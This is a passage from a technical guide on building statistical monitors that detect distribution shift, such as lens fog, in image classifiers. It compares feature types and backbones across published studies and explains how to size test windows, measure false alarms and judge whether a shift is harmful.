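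In a small Vision Transformer with a 192-number embedding and 1,000 classes, the differences between class scores normally determine the whole embedding, so converting the embedding to softmax outputs loses no information. A test on the softmax outputs can still do better or worse than one on the embedding, but only because the same information is arranged differently.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can construct a shift that changes the images but not the features. They speculate that such shifts are very rare unless an attacker designs them. Some examples have since been found in medical images without an attacker.

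### The ranking in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared six kinds of features with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests:

- Raw pixels.
- Principal components, the 32 weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation between images.
- A random projection, which takes 32 weighted sums with random weights.
- The 32-number codes of an untrained autoencoder.
- The same codes after training.
- The ten softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 classifier.

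The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that each one detected.

| Features | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 30% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 15% | 23% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 27% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 31% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
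| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The softmax outputs did best at every window length. With 50 images they detected as many shifts as raw pixels did with 500. The Bonferroni correction explains only a small part of this tenfold difference. Correcting for the 3,072 pixel values of a colour photograph in these experiments, instead of ten features, roughly doubles the window needed. The rest must come from how strongly the features respond to the shift.

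With 10,000 images, the untrained autoencoder almost caught up, but the principal components did worse than even the raw pixels. The 32 components keep about 80% of the variation in the colour photographs. Some shifts probably lie in the other 20%, and a longer window cannot help detect those.

The average also doesn't show that the ranking changed between conditions. With ten images, MMD on the untrained autoencoder's codes detected strong noise in 50% of trials, against 17% for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs. With 50 images, the tests on the softmax outputs detected strong rotations and zooms in 70% of trials, against 37% for MMD on the codes. The two methods used different statistics as well as different features, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

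### Shifts that the classifier's outputs miss

Roschewitz and colleagues tested features on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a diagnostic classifier's outputs, and MMD tests on the embeddings from five ResNet-50 encoders. One encoder had random weights, one was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and one was the diagnostic classifier itself. The other two were trained by self-supervision, without labels, to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. One of these was trained on ImageNet and the other on medical images of the kind under test.

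When the share of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, which is no better than chance. Training a classifier to detect pneumonia does little to make it score men and women differently, so its outputs barely change. Tests on features from the self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. With 250 mammogram exams of four images each, tests on outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from every encoder except the random one detected at least 80%.

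Taking features from an earlier layer of the deployed classifier only partly solves the problem. With features from either of the two encoders trained on labels, the test missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one X-ray collection, even with large windows. All five encoders shared an architecture and a test, so the difference in results comes from their training. The self-supervised encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images. A builder can therefore start with a public encoder and may not need to train one.

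These comparisons are more informative than most because Roschewitz and colleagues also tested windows with no shift. False alarms stayed near the intended 5%, except on the mammograms, where the tests on outputs raised slightly more, so the 25% detection rate of those tests is slightly inflated.

Tests on outputs were best at detecting changes in how common a disease is, while tests on embeddings detected fewer than half of these shifts. Tests on outputs can also do better when the images change. Roschewitz and colleagues cite an earlier study of retinal images by Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, in which MMD was less accurate than tests on outputs.

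Because the kind of shift isn't known in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues combined tests on the classifier's outputs and on self-supervised features. Their "Duo" detector runs one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per class on the outputs and one MMD test on the features, then applies a Bonferroni correction to all $C + 1$ p-values. With 1,000 images, it detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. The correction suits a classifier with two or four classes, but with 1,000 classes MMD would have to reach a p-value of 0.00005, which takes about 20,000 permutations. Splitting the false-alarm rate equally between the MMD test and the output tests avoids this problem.

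### Small faults and pooling

Pooling condenses a whole picture into one embedding, and it can erase a small fault. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, altered tiny areas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel X-rays. The alterations were dots or squares a few pixels wide, or blurred patches. They then trained a linear classifier to tell altered images from clean ones using only the embedding.

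For five large Vision Transformers, the class token gave an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.524, which is practically chance. The vectors for the altered patches, taken from the same forward pass, gave an AUROC of nearly 1. The change was present in the patch vectors, but pooling diluted it. Averaging all the patch vectors did not help with the smallest blurs.

A windowed test can detect some signals that are this weak in single images. If the linear classifier's score is normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.524 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.085, and a test on the average score would need about 850 images for 80% power at the 5% level. At an AUROC of 0.500, this test could not detect the shift with a window of any length.

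A scratch on a fixed camera's lens stays in one place, so the builder can test the vector at each patch position separately. ViT-B/16 divides a picture 224 pixels wide into 196 patches with 768 numbers each, or about 150,000 features. With a Bonferroni correction, the window length that Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests need grows slowly with the number of features, so testing all of them takes a window only 1.5 times as long as testing 768. Fog covers the whole picture, so pooling the patches should weaken its signal much less than a scratch's.

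### Three backbones on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared three pretrained ImageNet classifiers under 18 shifts. The classifiers were ResNet-50, MobileNetV3-S (a small convolutional network) and ViT-T (a small Vision Transformer). Sixteen of the shifts altered ordinary ImageNet pictures: five adversarial attacks, four levels of noise, four rotations between 5 and 25 degrees, and three levels of zooming out. The other two replaced the pictures with ImageNet-O, which shows unfamiliar things, or ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are difficult to classify.

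They repeated everything on 15 random splits of the data, with windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The table gives AUROC across the shifts for four of the statistics.

| Statistic | Window | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detection | 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Coverage-based detection | 50 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Coverage-based detection | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
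| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, softmax outputs | 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, softmax outputs | 50 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, softmax outputs | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, embeddings | 10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, embeddings | 50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, embeddings | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| MMD, embeddings | 10 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
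| MMD, embeddings | 50 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| MMD, embeddings | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

With windows of ten images, ViT-T is the best backbone for coverage-based detection, MobileNetV3-S for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on softmax outputs, and ResNet-50 for both tests on embeddings. With 50 images, the three backbones perform equally well for coverage-based detection. Bar-Shalom and colleagues recommend ViT-T for small windows, but this advice applies mainly to their own method, whose threshold the builder has to reset from data.

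Differences of about 0.05 in the table's AUROC values could be chance, since more images should not make a test worse, yet AUROC sometimes fell as the window grew. For Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on ResNet-50's embeddings, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68 when the window grew from 10 to 20 images, and from 0.81 to 0.75 between 50 and 100.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for single shifts differ far more between methods than the averages do. With ten images from ImageNet-O, MMD on embeddings had an AUROC of 0.96 and Kolmogorov-Smirnov on softmax outputs had 0.62. With 1,000 images and the mildest zoom, the softmax outputs scored 1.00, while on embeddings Kolmogorov-Smirnov scored 0.41 and MMD 0.18. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the zoomed windows usually looked more normal than the unaltered ones, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not explain. On ImageNet-A, every method scored at least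 0.98 with ten images. These results favor embeddings for detecting unfamiliar objects and softmax outputs for detecting a slightly wrong zoom.

### Aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) for ten epochs each on one collection of aerial photographs. They then ran tests on the embeddings of images from two other collections, AID and UC Merced, in windows of 16, 32 and 64. They used Alibi Detect for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, MMD and least-squares density difference tests, and NannyML, another open-source library, for its own Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances.

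On AID, the milder shift, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for ResNet-18, 6.7 for ResNet-50 and 4.6 for ViT-B/16, about two-thirds as much as on UC Merced.

The detection rates varied with the backbone, but they are not enough to determine which is best. Almansour and Tonguz report how often shifted windows raised an alarm, but their main text does not report how often unshifted windows did. Suppose fog shifts a feature's mean by 0.3 standard deviations on each of two backbones, and the builder tests that mean in windows of 16. If the real false-alarm rate is 5% on one backbone and 20% on the other, the detection rates will be 33% and 64%, even though both backbones respond equally to fog.

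Real false-alarm rates can differ in this way if the reference set contains images from the backbone's training set. A network is often more confident on its training images, so any new image looks shifted, and the gap is likely to be larger for a network that has memorised more. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on one set of images and taking the reference set from another.

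Almansour and Tonguz also timed the detectors. Alibi Detect's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was faster than NannyML's. MMD and least-squares density difference need more arithmetic but were faster still because they ran on a graphics processor. The single-image methods took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image. All these timings exclude the network that computes the features, so they don't measure the extra time a larger backbone takes. Computing the features adds no time if the deployed classifier already supplies them, but using another network requires a full extra pass for each tested image.

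### Foundation models on foggy streets

A vision foundation model is a large network trained on varied images for general use. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four families of these models on street scenes: CLIP, Grounding DINO, DINO and DINOv2. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and Grounding DINO learns to find objects described in words. DINO and its successor, DINOv2, learn by self-supervision.

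Keser and colleagues modelled the distribution of each network's embeddings on normal scenes and flagged pictures whose embeddings had a low probability under that model. They scored single pictures, not windows. The next table shows their results for simulated fog, using a normalizing flow (a network that learns the density of the features). The detection rates are for a threshold that also flags 5% of clear pictures. The last column gives the window length needed to detect light fog with 80% power at the 5% level, if the score is normally distributed and fog changes only its mean.

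| Network | Embedding size | Light fog detected | Heavy fog detected | Window for light fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet (RN50x64) | 1,024 | 33% | 79% | 5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 512 | 52% | 90% | 3 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 768 | 26% | 66% | 7 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 768 | 48% | 91% | 3 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 1,024 | 12% | 30% | 28 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 1,536 | 17% | 46% | 13 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 768 | 64% | 100% | 2 |
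| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 768 | 58% | 98% | 2 |

The choice of network affects detection much less in a window than on single pictures. On single pictures, Grounding DINO's Swin-B (a transformer that mixes information within local areas first) detected more than twice as many lightly fogged pictures as DINO's ViT-B/16, but its window is only five independent pictures shorter. The choice matters more for fainter fog, where every network needs a longer window.

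The deployed network's own outputs detected heavy fog poorly in a test by Keser and colleagues, who used a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The entropy of its outputs gave an AUROC of 0.64 and its largest class score gave 0.63, while Grounding DINO's embedding reached 1.00. A score based on the deployed network's gradients reached 0.98, so the fog did affect the network, but the effect hardly showed in its outputs.

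### Why backbones differ

Embedding size is the easiest explanation to check. With Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and a Bonferroni correction, going from 192 features to 2,048 lengthens the required window by only about a quarter. A test that sums squared differences, such as MMD with a wide kernel, would need a window about three times as long to detect the same total shift. But with ten images, MMD did better on ResNet-50's 2,048 features than on ViT-T's 192. Size also cannot explain any difference between the networks when the tests use softmax outputs in that experiment, because all three networks have 1,000 outputs.

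In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) also compared six encoders on images of tissue. They measured the Fréchet distance, which compares normal distributions fitted to two sets of embeddings. Between two halves of the same collection, the distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the encoder. To remove this difference in scale, they divided each encoder's distance between two collections by its distance between the two halves. The resulting ratio was 17.4 for an encoder with 512 features, 16.3 for one with 2,048 and 7.3 for one with 1,536, so the number of features did not predict the measured shift. Each set contained 25,000 images, far more than a monitor's window.

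Embeddings from different backbones differ in scale, and the bandwidth rule that Bar-Shalom and colleagues use for MMD depends on that scale. Some of the apparent differences between backbones in their MMD results could therefore come from the bandwidth rule. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests do not have this problem.

Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is a less likely cause than it seems. A builder can correct an overconfident network by mapping each confidence score to a lower one while keeping the scores in the same order, but this does not change the result of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on them. Detection depends on how far a shift moves the scores compared with their normal spread.

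Calibration can affect a test on the average score because it changes the spacing of the scores. On ResNet-50 with windows of 50, comparing average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.74, while coverage-based detection, which uses the same entropy at ten thresholds, gave 0.95. Part of this improvement comes from looking only for falling confidence, but the gap still suggests that much of the weakness of single scores on this network comes from averaging them.

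The evidence is strongest for the effect of training. Roschewitz and colleagues changed only the training of their ResNet-50 encoders and got very different detection rates. Keser and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of the same architecture. At the threshold that flags 5% of clear images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels detected 75% of heavy-fog images, while CLIP's ResNet-50 detected 47%. The order was reversed for Swin-B, which detected 65% after ImageNet training and 100% after Grounding DINO's training. Broader training therefore does not always make an encoder more sensitive to fog.

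It may even make a network less sensitive. DINOv2's networks did worst on fog in the driving study. In the tissue study, the three encoders that responded least to the change of collection were large ones trained with the DINOv2 method on very large, mostly private collections. A fourth DINOv2 encoder, Phikon-v2, was among the most sensitive, so the method alone does not explain the low sensitivity. All four responded much less to blur than to the alteration that disrupted them most, which was noise for three of them and heavy compression for the other. Such an encoder needs careful checking before it is used to detect a lens losing focus.

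Robustness could also hide a shift, since the outputs of a classifier that copes well with noise tend to change little. Averaged over the 16 altered versions of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 10.0 percentage points for ResNet-50, 13.5 for MobileNetV3-S and 17.5 for ViT-T. With windows of ten images, coverage-based tests followed the same order, detecting shift most easily with ViT-T and least easily with ResNet-50. With 20 images, however, shift was hardest to detect with MobileNetV3-S, and the tests on softmax outputs did not follow the order either, so robustness only partly explains the results.

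Even where a shift is easier to detect with a fragile network, that is no reason to prefer that network. One of the noise levels lowered ViT-T's accuracy by 24.6 points and ResNet-50's by only 5.8, so missing that shift would do much less harm with ResNet-50.

A shift can be detectable in a network's embeddings even if the network is robust to it. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined encoders for blood cell images. The scanner was so easy to identify from the embeddings that differences in how identifiable it was could not explain which encoder kept its accuracy best on other scanners. Removing the three directions that differed most between scanners, then retraining the classifier, raised the average F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights every class equally) on other scanners by 0.063 without lowering it on the original one. A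 monitor could track those three directions while the classifier runs without them.

### Why architecture is still an open question

No study here varies only the architecture. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' networks also differ in size and in accuracy on unaltered images, which was 80% for ResNet-50, 65% for MobileNetV3-S and 75% for ViT-T. Almansour and Tonguz gave their networks the same training on aerial photographs, but ViT-B/16 is several times larger than either ResNet. The results also don't support a conclusion about Vision Transformers as a group, because ViT-T lost the most accuracy of the three ImageNet networks, while ViT-B/16 lost the least on aerial photographs.

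The closest comparisons show no consistent advantage for either transformers or ResNets. CLIP's ResNet and ViT-B/16 were trained on the same images and captions, although they differ in size. The transformer detected more simulated fog, the ResNet detected more simulated rain on the lens (96% against 88%), and they were nearly equal on real rain and snow. On retinal photographs, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between a self-supervised Vision Transformer and self-supervised ResNet-50s. Muthyala and colleagues tested their smallest alterations with a DINO-trained ResNet-50 and got chance-level results, as they had with the transformers, which suggests that pooling is the cause.

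Patch size seemed to matter in the driving study. With a flow modelling the embeddings, DINO's ViT-B/8, whose patches are half as wide as ViT-B/16's, detected 48% of light fog, compared with 26% for ViT-B/16. But when Keser and colleagues modelled the same embeddings with a mixture of normal distributions, both networks detected 28%.

A fair experiment would train a ResNet and a Vision Transformer of similar size on the same images with the same objective, and reduce their embeddings to the same length. It would repeat the training several times, because two runs of one architecture can differ. It would set each threshold to give the same measured false-alarm rate, then compare power over several shifts and window lengths.

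Without waiting for that experiment, the builder can find out which candidate network needs the shortest window by measuring effect sizes on fogged copies of local pictures, as for the window length. The builder should pick the most responsive features on one half of the pictures and measure their effect sizes on the other half. If 500 clear pictures and 500 different foggy ones go through a network with 2,048 independent features, and fog affects none of those features, the largest apparent effect size will still be about 0.2 by chance. A builder who relied on that figure would choose a window of about 155 images for a feature that does not respond to fog.

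## Testing the monitor before it is relied on

The builder can predict the monitor's power and detection delay from an effect size measured on a few hundred images. This prediction assumes that the images are independent, that the threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate, and that real faults resemble the simulated ones. The builder can check all three assumptions by running the monitor on recorded images.

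Another person should be able to repeat the trial and get the same numbers, so the builder writes down the shifts, window lengths, backbones, number of trials and pass marks in advance, and keeps the image lists and random seeds. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study of medical risk models, is a strict example. It fixed the number of repetitions after a pilot, did not change it once results were in, and redrew no repetitions. If nobody recorded how a choice was made, the builder can still report results for every option. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which tests monitors for a robot-control network, reports results for each of the three layers it used.

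### Splitting by source image

The builder needs three sets of images: a training set for the backbone and anything else fitted to data, a reference set, and a trial set that supplies every test window. The builder assigns each source image to one set before making altered copies, which stay in the same set. Related images, such as the frames of one animal visit, also stay together. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, split their X-rays and mammograms by patient.

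This rule is easy to break by accident. In Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*, a worked example for the Alibi Detect software library, each corrupted set contains altered copies of all 10,000 test images. The code uses 5,000 of the original test images as its reference set, so half of the images in each corrupted set are altered copies of reference images.

If a corruption moves a feature by about the same amount in every image, this overlap cuts the variance of the difference between the two averages to a third of what separate images would give. Measured power is then too high when the true power is above 50%, and too low when it is below. The example uses the most severe corruptions and very large samples, so its tests would have detected the corruptions anyway, but the same code would give misleading results for faint fog.

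The trial set needs two parts. The builder sets the thresholds on unshifted windows from one part and measures false alarms on the other, because the false-alarm rate on the windows used to set a 5% threshold is 5% by construction.

Images assumed to be unshifted may in fact be shifted. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposedly a random split. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set and were more open in the test set. If false alarms are too frequent, the builder should look at the images before changing the threshold.

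### How many unshifted windows

The builder measures false alarms first, because a power figure means little if the false-alarm rate is wrong. If a test raises an alarm with probability $p$, the rate measured on $n$ independent windows has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. To estimate $p$ to within $e$, the builder therefore needs

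$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

| Rate to measure | Margin | Independent windows | Images at $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 80% | 5 points | 246 | 24,600 |
| False alarms, 5% | 1 point | 1,825 | 182,500 |
| False alarms, 1% | 0.2 points | 9,508 | 950,800 |
| False alarms, 1 in 3,000 | a fifth of the rate | 288,000 | 28.8 million |

Collecting 182,500 images takes 18 days at 10,000 images a day. A camera trap with three visits a day would need 167 years, so its builder has to pool recordings from many cameras or accept wide error bars.

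Researchers often leave out these error bars. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2017) reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal. Of these, 93 did not mention the error that comes from a limited number of repetitions.

### Resampling from a small pool

A builder with too few images may draw thousands of random windows from a small pool. The windows then share images, so the formula above gives error bars that are far too small.

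If a 5% test on the mean of one feature is checked on 10,000 random windows of 100 images, all drawn from a pool of 1,000 unshifted images, the binomial formula gives the measured false-alarm rate a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. But the pool's average differs by chance from the true average, and this affects every window, so drawing more windows does not remove the error. If the pool's average is one standard error too high, the measured rate settles at about 8%, and if it is one standard error too low, at about 2%.

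The real standard error is about 3.5 points, the same as for 40 independent windows. It is safe to count only the separate windows that the pool could fill, which is 10 here, because with enough draws the real error is no larger than this count implies. Morris and colleagues point out that resampled results describe an infinite population exactly like the data in hand.

Resampling cannot confirm a false alarm rate of 1 in 3,000. With the threshold set for that rate, the same pool would give a rate of about 1 in 1,800 if its average were one standard error too high, and 1 in 23,000 if it were one standard error too low. Rare false alarms also tend to come from rare conditions, which a small pool probably does not contain.

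Even with independent windows, a very low false-alarm rate is hard to verify. If 9,000 windows produce no alarm, the builder can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, but a monitor with a rate of exactly 1 in 3,000 would pass this check only 5% of the time. In practice, the builder checks the calibration at a 5% false-alarm rate, extrapolates to the stricter threshold, and runs the monitor silently for a period to catch large errors.

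### Filling the grid

The builder first sets a separate threshold for each combination of backbone and window length, so that all of them produce the same number of false alarms per month. The builder then tests each combination at every shift intensity, keeping its threshold fixed, and records power and delay.

The shift intensities used in the test should cover the range in which accuracy starts to fall. *CNS-Bench* (2025) grades image shifts on a continuous scale and measures accuracy at each step. For CLIP's ResNet-50, accuracy was 81% with no shift, 80% at step 1, 74% at step 2 and 67% at step 2.5. Testing only at steps 0 and 2.5 would not show whether the monitor raises an alarm before most of this drop occurs. A continuous scale also makes it easy to simulate gradual drift by raising the intensity a little with each image.

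For partial shifts, the builder alters a tenth or half of the images in each window. The builder can measure power on fully formed windows, but measuring delay requires whole streams that begin with normal images and shift at a random point. Cobb and colleagues define the expected delay over streams with no alarm before the shift. The builder should also report how many streams had an alarm before the shift and how many ended without any alarm, because averaging the delay over only the successful detections would make a weak monitor look fast.

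All backbones should be tested on the same windows, so that chance variation in which windows are drawn affects them equally. Suppose one backbone detects the shift in 80% of 400 windows and another in 75%. The difference has a standard error of 2.9 points if each backbone is tested on a separate set of 400 windows, but 1.6 points if both are tested on the same set and their outcomes differ on only a tenth of it.

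The normal approximation can be used to check the measured cells. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for robots, on streams of shifted episodes at a 5% false-alarm rate. It measures delay by the step at which the monitor first raised an alarm. The rank correlation between predicted and measured delays was at least 0.95 in every environment. If the measured cells in a builder's own grid differ greatly from the approximation, the images may be correlated or the code may contain a mistake.

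Real shifts need their own rows, because synthetic corruptions can be a poor guide to them. Stammel and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from one scanner, tested them on images from another, and checked whether simple alterations, such as blur or higher contrast, predicted the change in performance. Performance changes under the best of these alterations had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real changes, compared with 0.93 for images from a generative model that imitated the other scanner. They used each simple alteration at a single strength and measured performance rather than detection, but a monitor tuned on blur could have the same problem.

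A recording of one fogged lens can fill hundreds of windows, but they all come from the same fault. They give a precise estimate of the monitor's power against that fault but little evidence of its power against others.

### How many trials published results rest on

Each single-shift detection rate in *Failing Loudly* comes from roughly 30 trials, which gives a standard error of up to 0.09. Those trials appear to combine five random splits, three fractions of affected images and two datasets. Each exact condition would then have only five trials, and a test that detects the shift in all five could still have a true power of 55%.

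The five trials are not fully independent because each split divides the same 20,000 images into reference and test halves. At the largest window size of 10,000 images, the windows from any two trials share about half their source images.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 15 splits, each with 1,000 trial images. A 1,000-image window uses every trial image in a split, so each split gives one independent window. With 15 windows, the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate that can be measured is 6.7%, and finding no false alarms is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

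With 15 independent windows of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. The 0.41 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on embeddings under the mildest zoom could easily be due to chance. MMD's 0.18 is about three standard errors below 0.5, so it is probably not due to chance. These figures are rough because the zoomed windows were altered copies of the normal ones.

### Why AUROC does not predict alarms

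Because AUROC ignores the alarm threshold, two monitors with an AUROC of 0.90 can behave very differently.

Suppose the shift raises monitor A's normally distributed scores by 1.8 standard deviations. On monitor B, it raises the scores of 80% of windows far above any unshifted score and leaves the other 20% unchanged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Power at 5% false alarms | Power at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
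| A | 0.90 | 57% | 10% |
| B | 0.90 | 81% | 80% |

If a slightly larger shift in scores raised its AUROC to 0.93, monitor A would rank above monitor B but still detect only 16% of shifted windows at the stricter level.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, report results for ODIN, a detector that scores single images. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.90 at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from images in CIFAR-10, the dataset its network was trained on. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

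Another common measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, uses a different threshold for each shift, but an operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which shift will come. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on normal images, or on a separate shift not used in the final test, and keeping it for everything else.

AUROC is still useful for discarding weak features early, when there are too few images to set a threshold, but it cannot show how often or how soon the operator will get an alarm.

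### An example grid and an acceptance rule

The grid below is calculated from the normal approximation, not measured in an experiment. It assumes 10,000 independent images a day, non-overlapping windows, a very large reference set, a test on one feature's mean in a known direction, and one false alarm a month. The effect sizes for the two backbones are invented. Each cell gives the test's power on a window containing only shifted images, then the average detection delay, in images, when the shift starts at a random point in a window.

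| Shift | Backbone | Shift in window mean | $k = 100$ | $k = 200$ | $k = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | A | 0.20 | 8%, 1,270 | 35%, 620 | 84%, 550 |
| Light fog | B | 0.10 | 1%, 12,300 | 4%, 5,550 | 16%, 2,630 |
| Moderate fog | A | 0.50 | 94%, 120 | over 99%, 190 | over 99%, 320 |
| Moderate fog | B | 0.30 | 34%, 320 | 85%, 270 | over 99%, 400 |
| Moderate fog, half the images | A | 0.25 | 18%, 570 | 63%, 370 | 98%, 450 |
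| Moderate fog, half the images | B | 0.15 | 3%, 3,530 | 14%, 1,500 | 50%, 900 |

Suppose light fog hardly affects accuracy but moderate fog lowers it, even when only half the images are foggy. The builder could require at least 80% power and an average delay of at most 500 images, whether moderate fog is in all the images or half of them. Only backbone A with a window of 400 meets both requirements. With a window of 200, backbone A detects the half-fogged stream sooner on average but misses 37% of half-fogged windows, so a window without an alarm would be weak evidence that the lens is clear.

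The builder then accepts this design only if it passes three checks:

1. The monitor runs silently for three months, while someone confirms that the lens stays clean. This gives 2,250 windows. Between 4% and 6% of them should exceed the 5% threshold, and fewer than seven should exceed the operating threshold, where the expected number is three. A monitor with three times the intended false-alarm rate would reach seven about 79% of the time.
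2. For each kind of moderate fog, at least 87 of 100 independent windows raise an alarm. If the true power were only 80%, this would happen less than 5% of the time.
3. In 100 separate streams of each kind, the average delay plus two standard errors stays below 500 images.

The fog checks need images that were not used to choose the design. If 20 designs all had a true power of 80% and each was tested on 100 windows, the best of them would probably detect the shift in about 87 windows by luck and pass.

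## Deciding what an alarm means

A windowed test detects changes in the images, but the operator mainly wants to know whether the classifier has become less accurate. A statistically significant shift can leave accuracy unchanged, and longer windows make alarms of this kind more common because they can detect smaller shifts. At the 5% level, a test on a window of 10,000 images has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.025 standard deviations in one feature's mean. A shift that small usually doesn't reduce accuracy, unless it comes from a few badly damaged images.

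### Harmless shifts and undetected harm

The sixes in MNIST's official training and test images are drawn differently, but this shift is harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two sets, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the Bonferroni threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Their check for harm, which uses a few labelled images, still classed the shift as harmless.

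They found a more visible case in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference images showed the objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the test images from 180 to 355 degrees. The monitor detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. When they shuffled the angles before splitting the images, the monitor found no shift.

A test can also miss a shift that lowers accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs that differs from CIFAR-10 only in subtle details of how its makers collected it, yet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 are markedly less accurate on it. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a classifier's softmax outputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The tests detected the shift in 5% of windows of 20 images and 12% of windows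 of 50. Counting disagreements within a group of separately trained classifiers detected it in 74% of windows of 50. Much of the problem was therefore in the features tested, rather than the window length.

### Labelling the most unusual images

Labels are the most direct evidence of harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images in the window from those in the reference set. They picked the images it most confidently assigned to the window and compared the deployed classifier's accuracy on them with its normal accuracy. In their experiments, this comparison separated harmful shifts from harmless ones and needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

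Checking the most unusual images helps when a shift affects only a few. Suppose fog covers a tenth of the images and lowers accuracy on them from 95% to 55%, so overall accuracy falls only to 91%. A random sample of 100 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. But among 20 foggy images, the operator would expect nine errors instead of one.

Accuracy will usually be lower on the strangest images than overall, so the operator also needs a random sample to estimate how far overall accuracy has fallen. The method depends on the new classifier learning what has changed, which often fails with a window of 50 images. With so few images, the operator can instead sort them by the feature that changed most.

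### Classifiers trained to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, tests for harm without labels for the new images. It trains new classifiers of the same kind as the deployed one to classify the original training images correctly while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the window. Disagreeing is easy if the window lies outside what the training images cover, but difficult if it resembles them, because what the new classifiers learn from the training images then also determines their answers on the window.

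On training images, the new classifier uses the ordinary loss. On a window image $x$ to which the deployed classifier assigns the label $f(x)$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat y_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\hat y_c$ is the probability it gives to class $c$. This loss pushes probability away from $f(x)$ and spreads it over the other classes. Each window image has a weight of $1/(k+1)$, so all $k$ of them together count for less than one training image.

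The full test has these steps:

1. Train a classifier to disagree on the window, and set aside the images on which it succeeds.
2. Train another on the remaining images, and continue up to five classifiers.
3. Compute the share of the window on which at least one of them disagreed with the deployed classifier.
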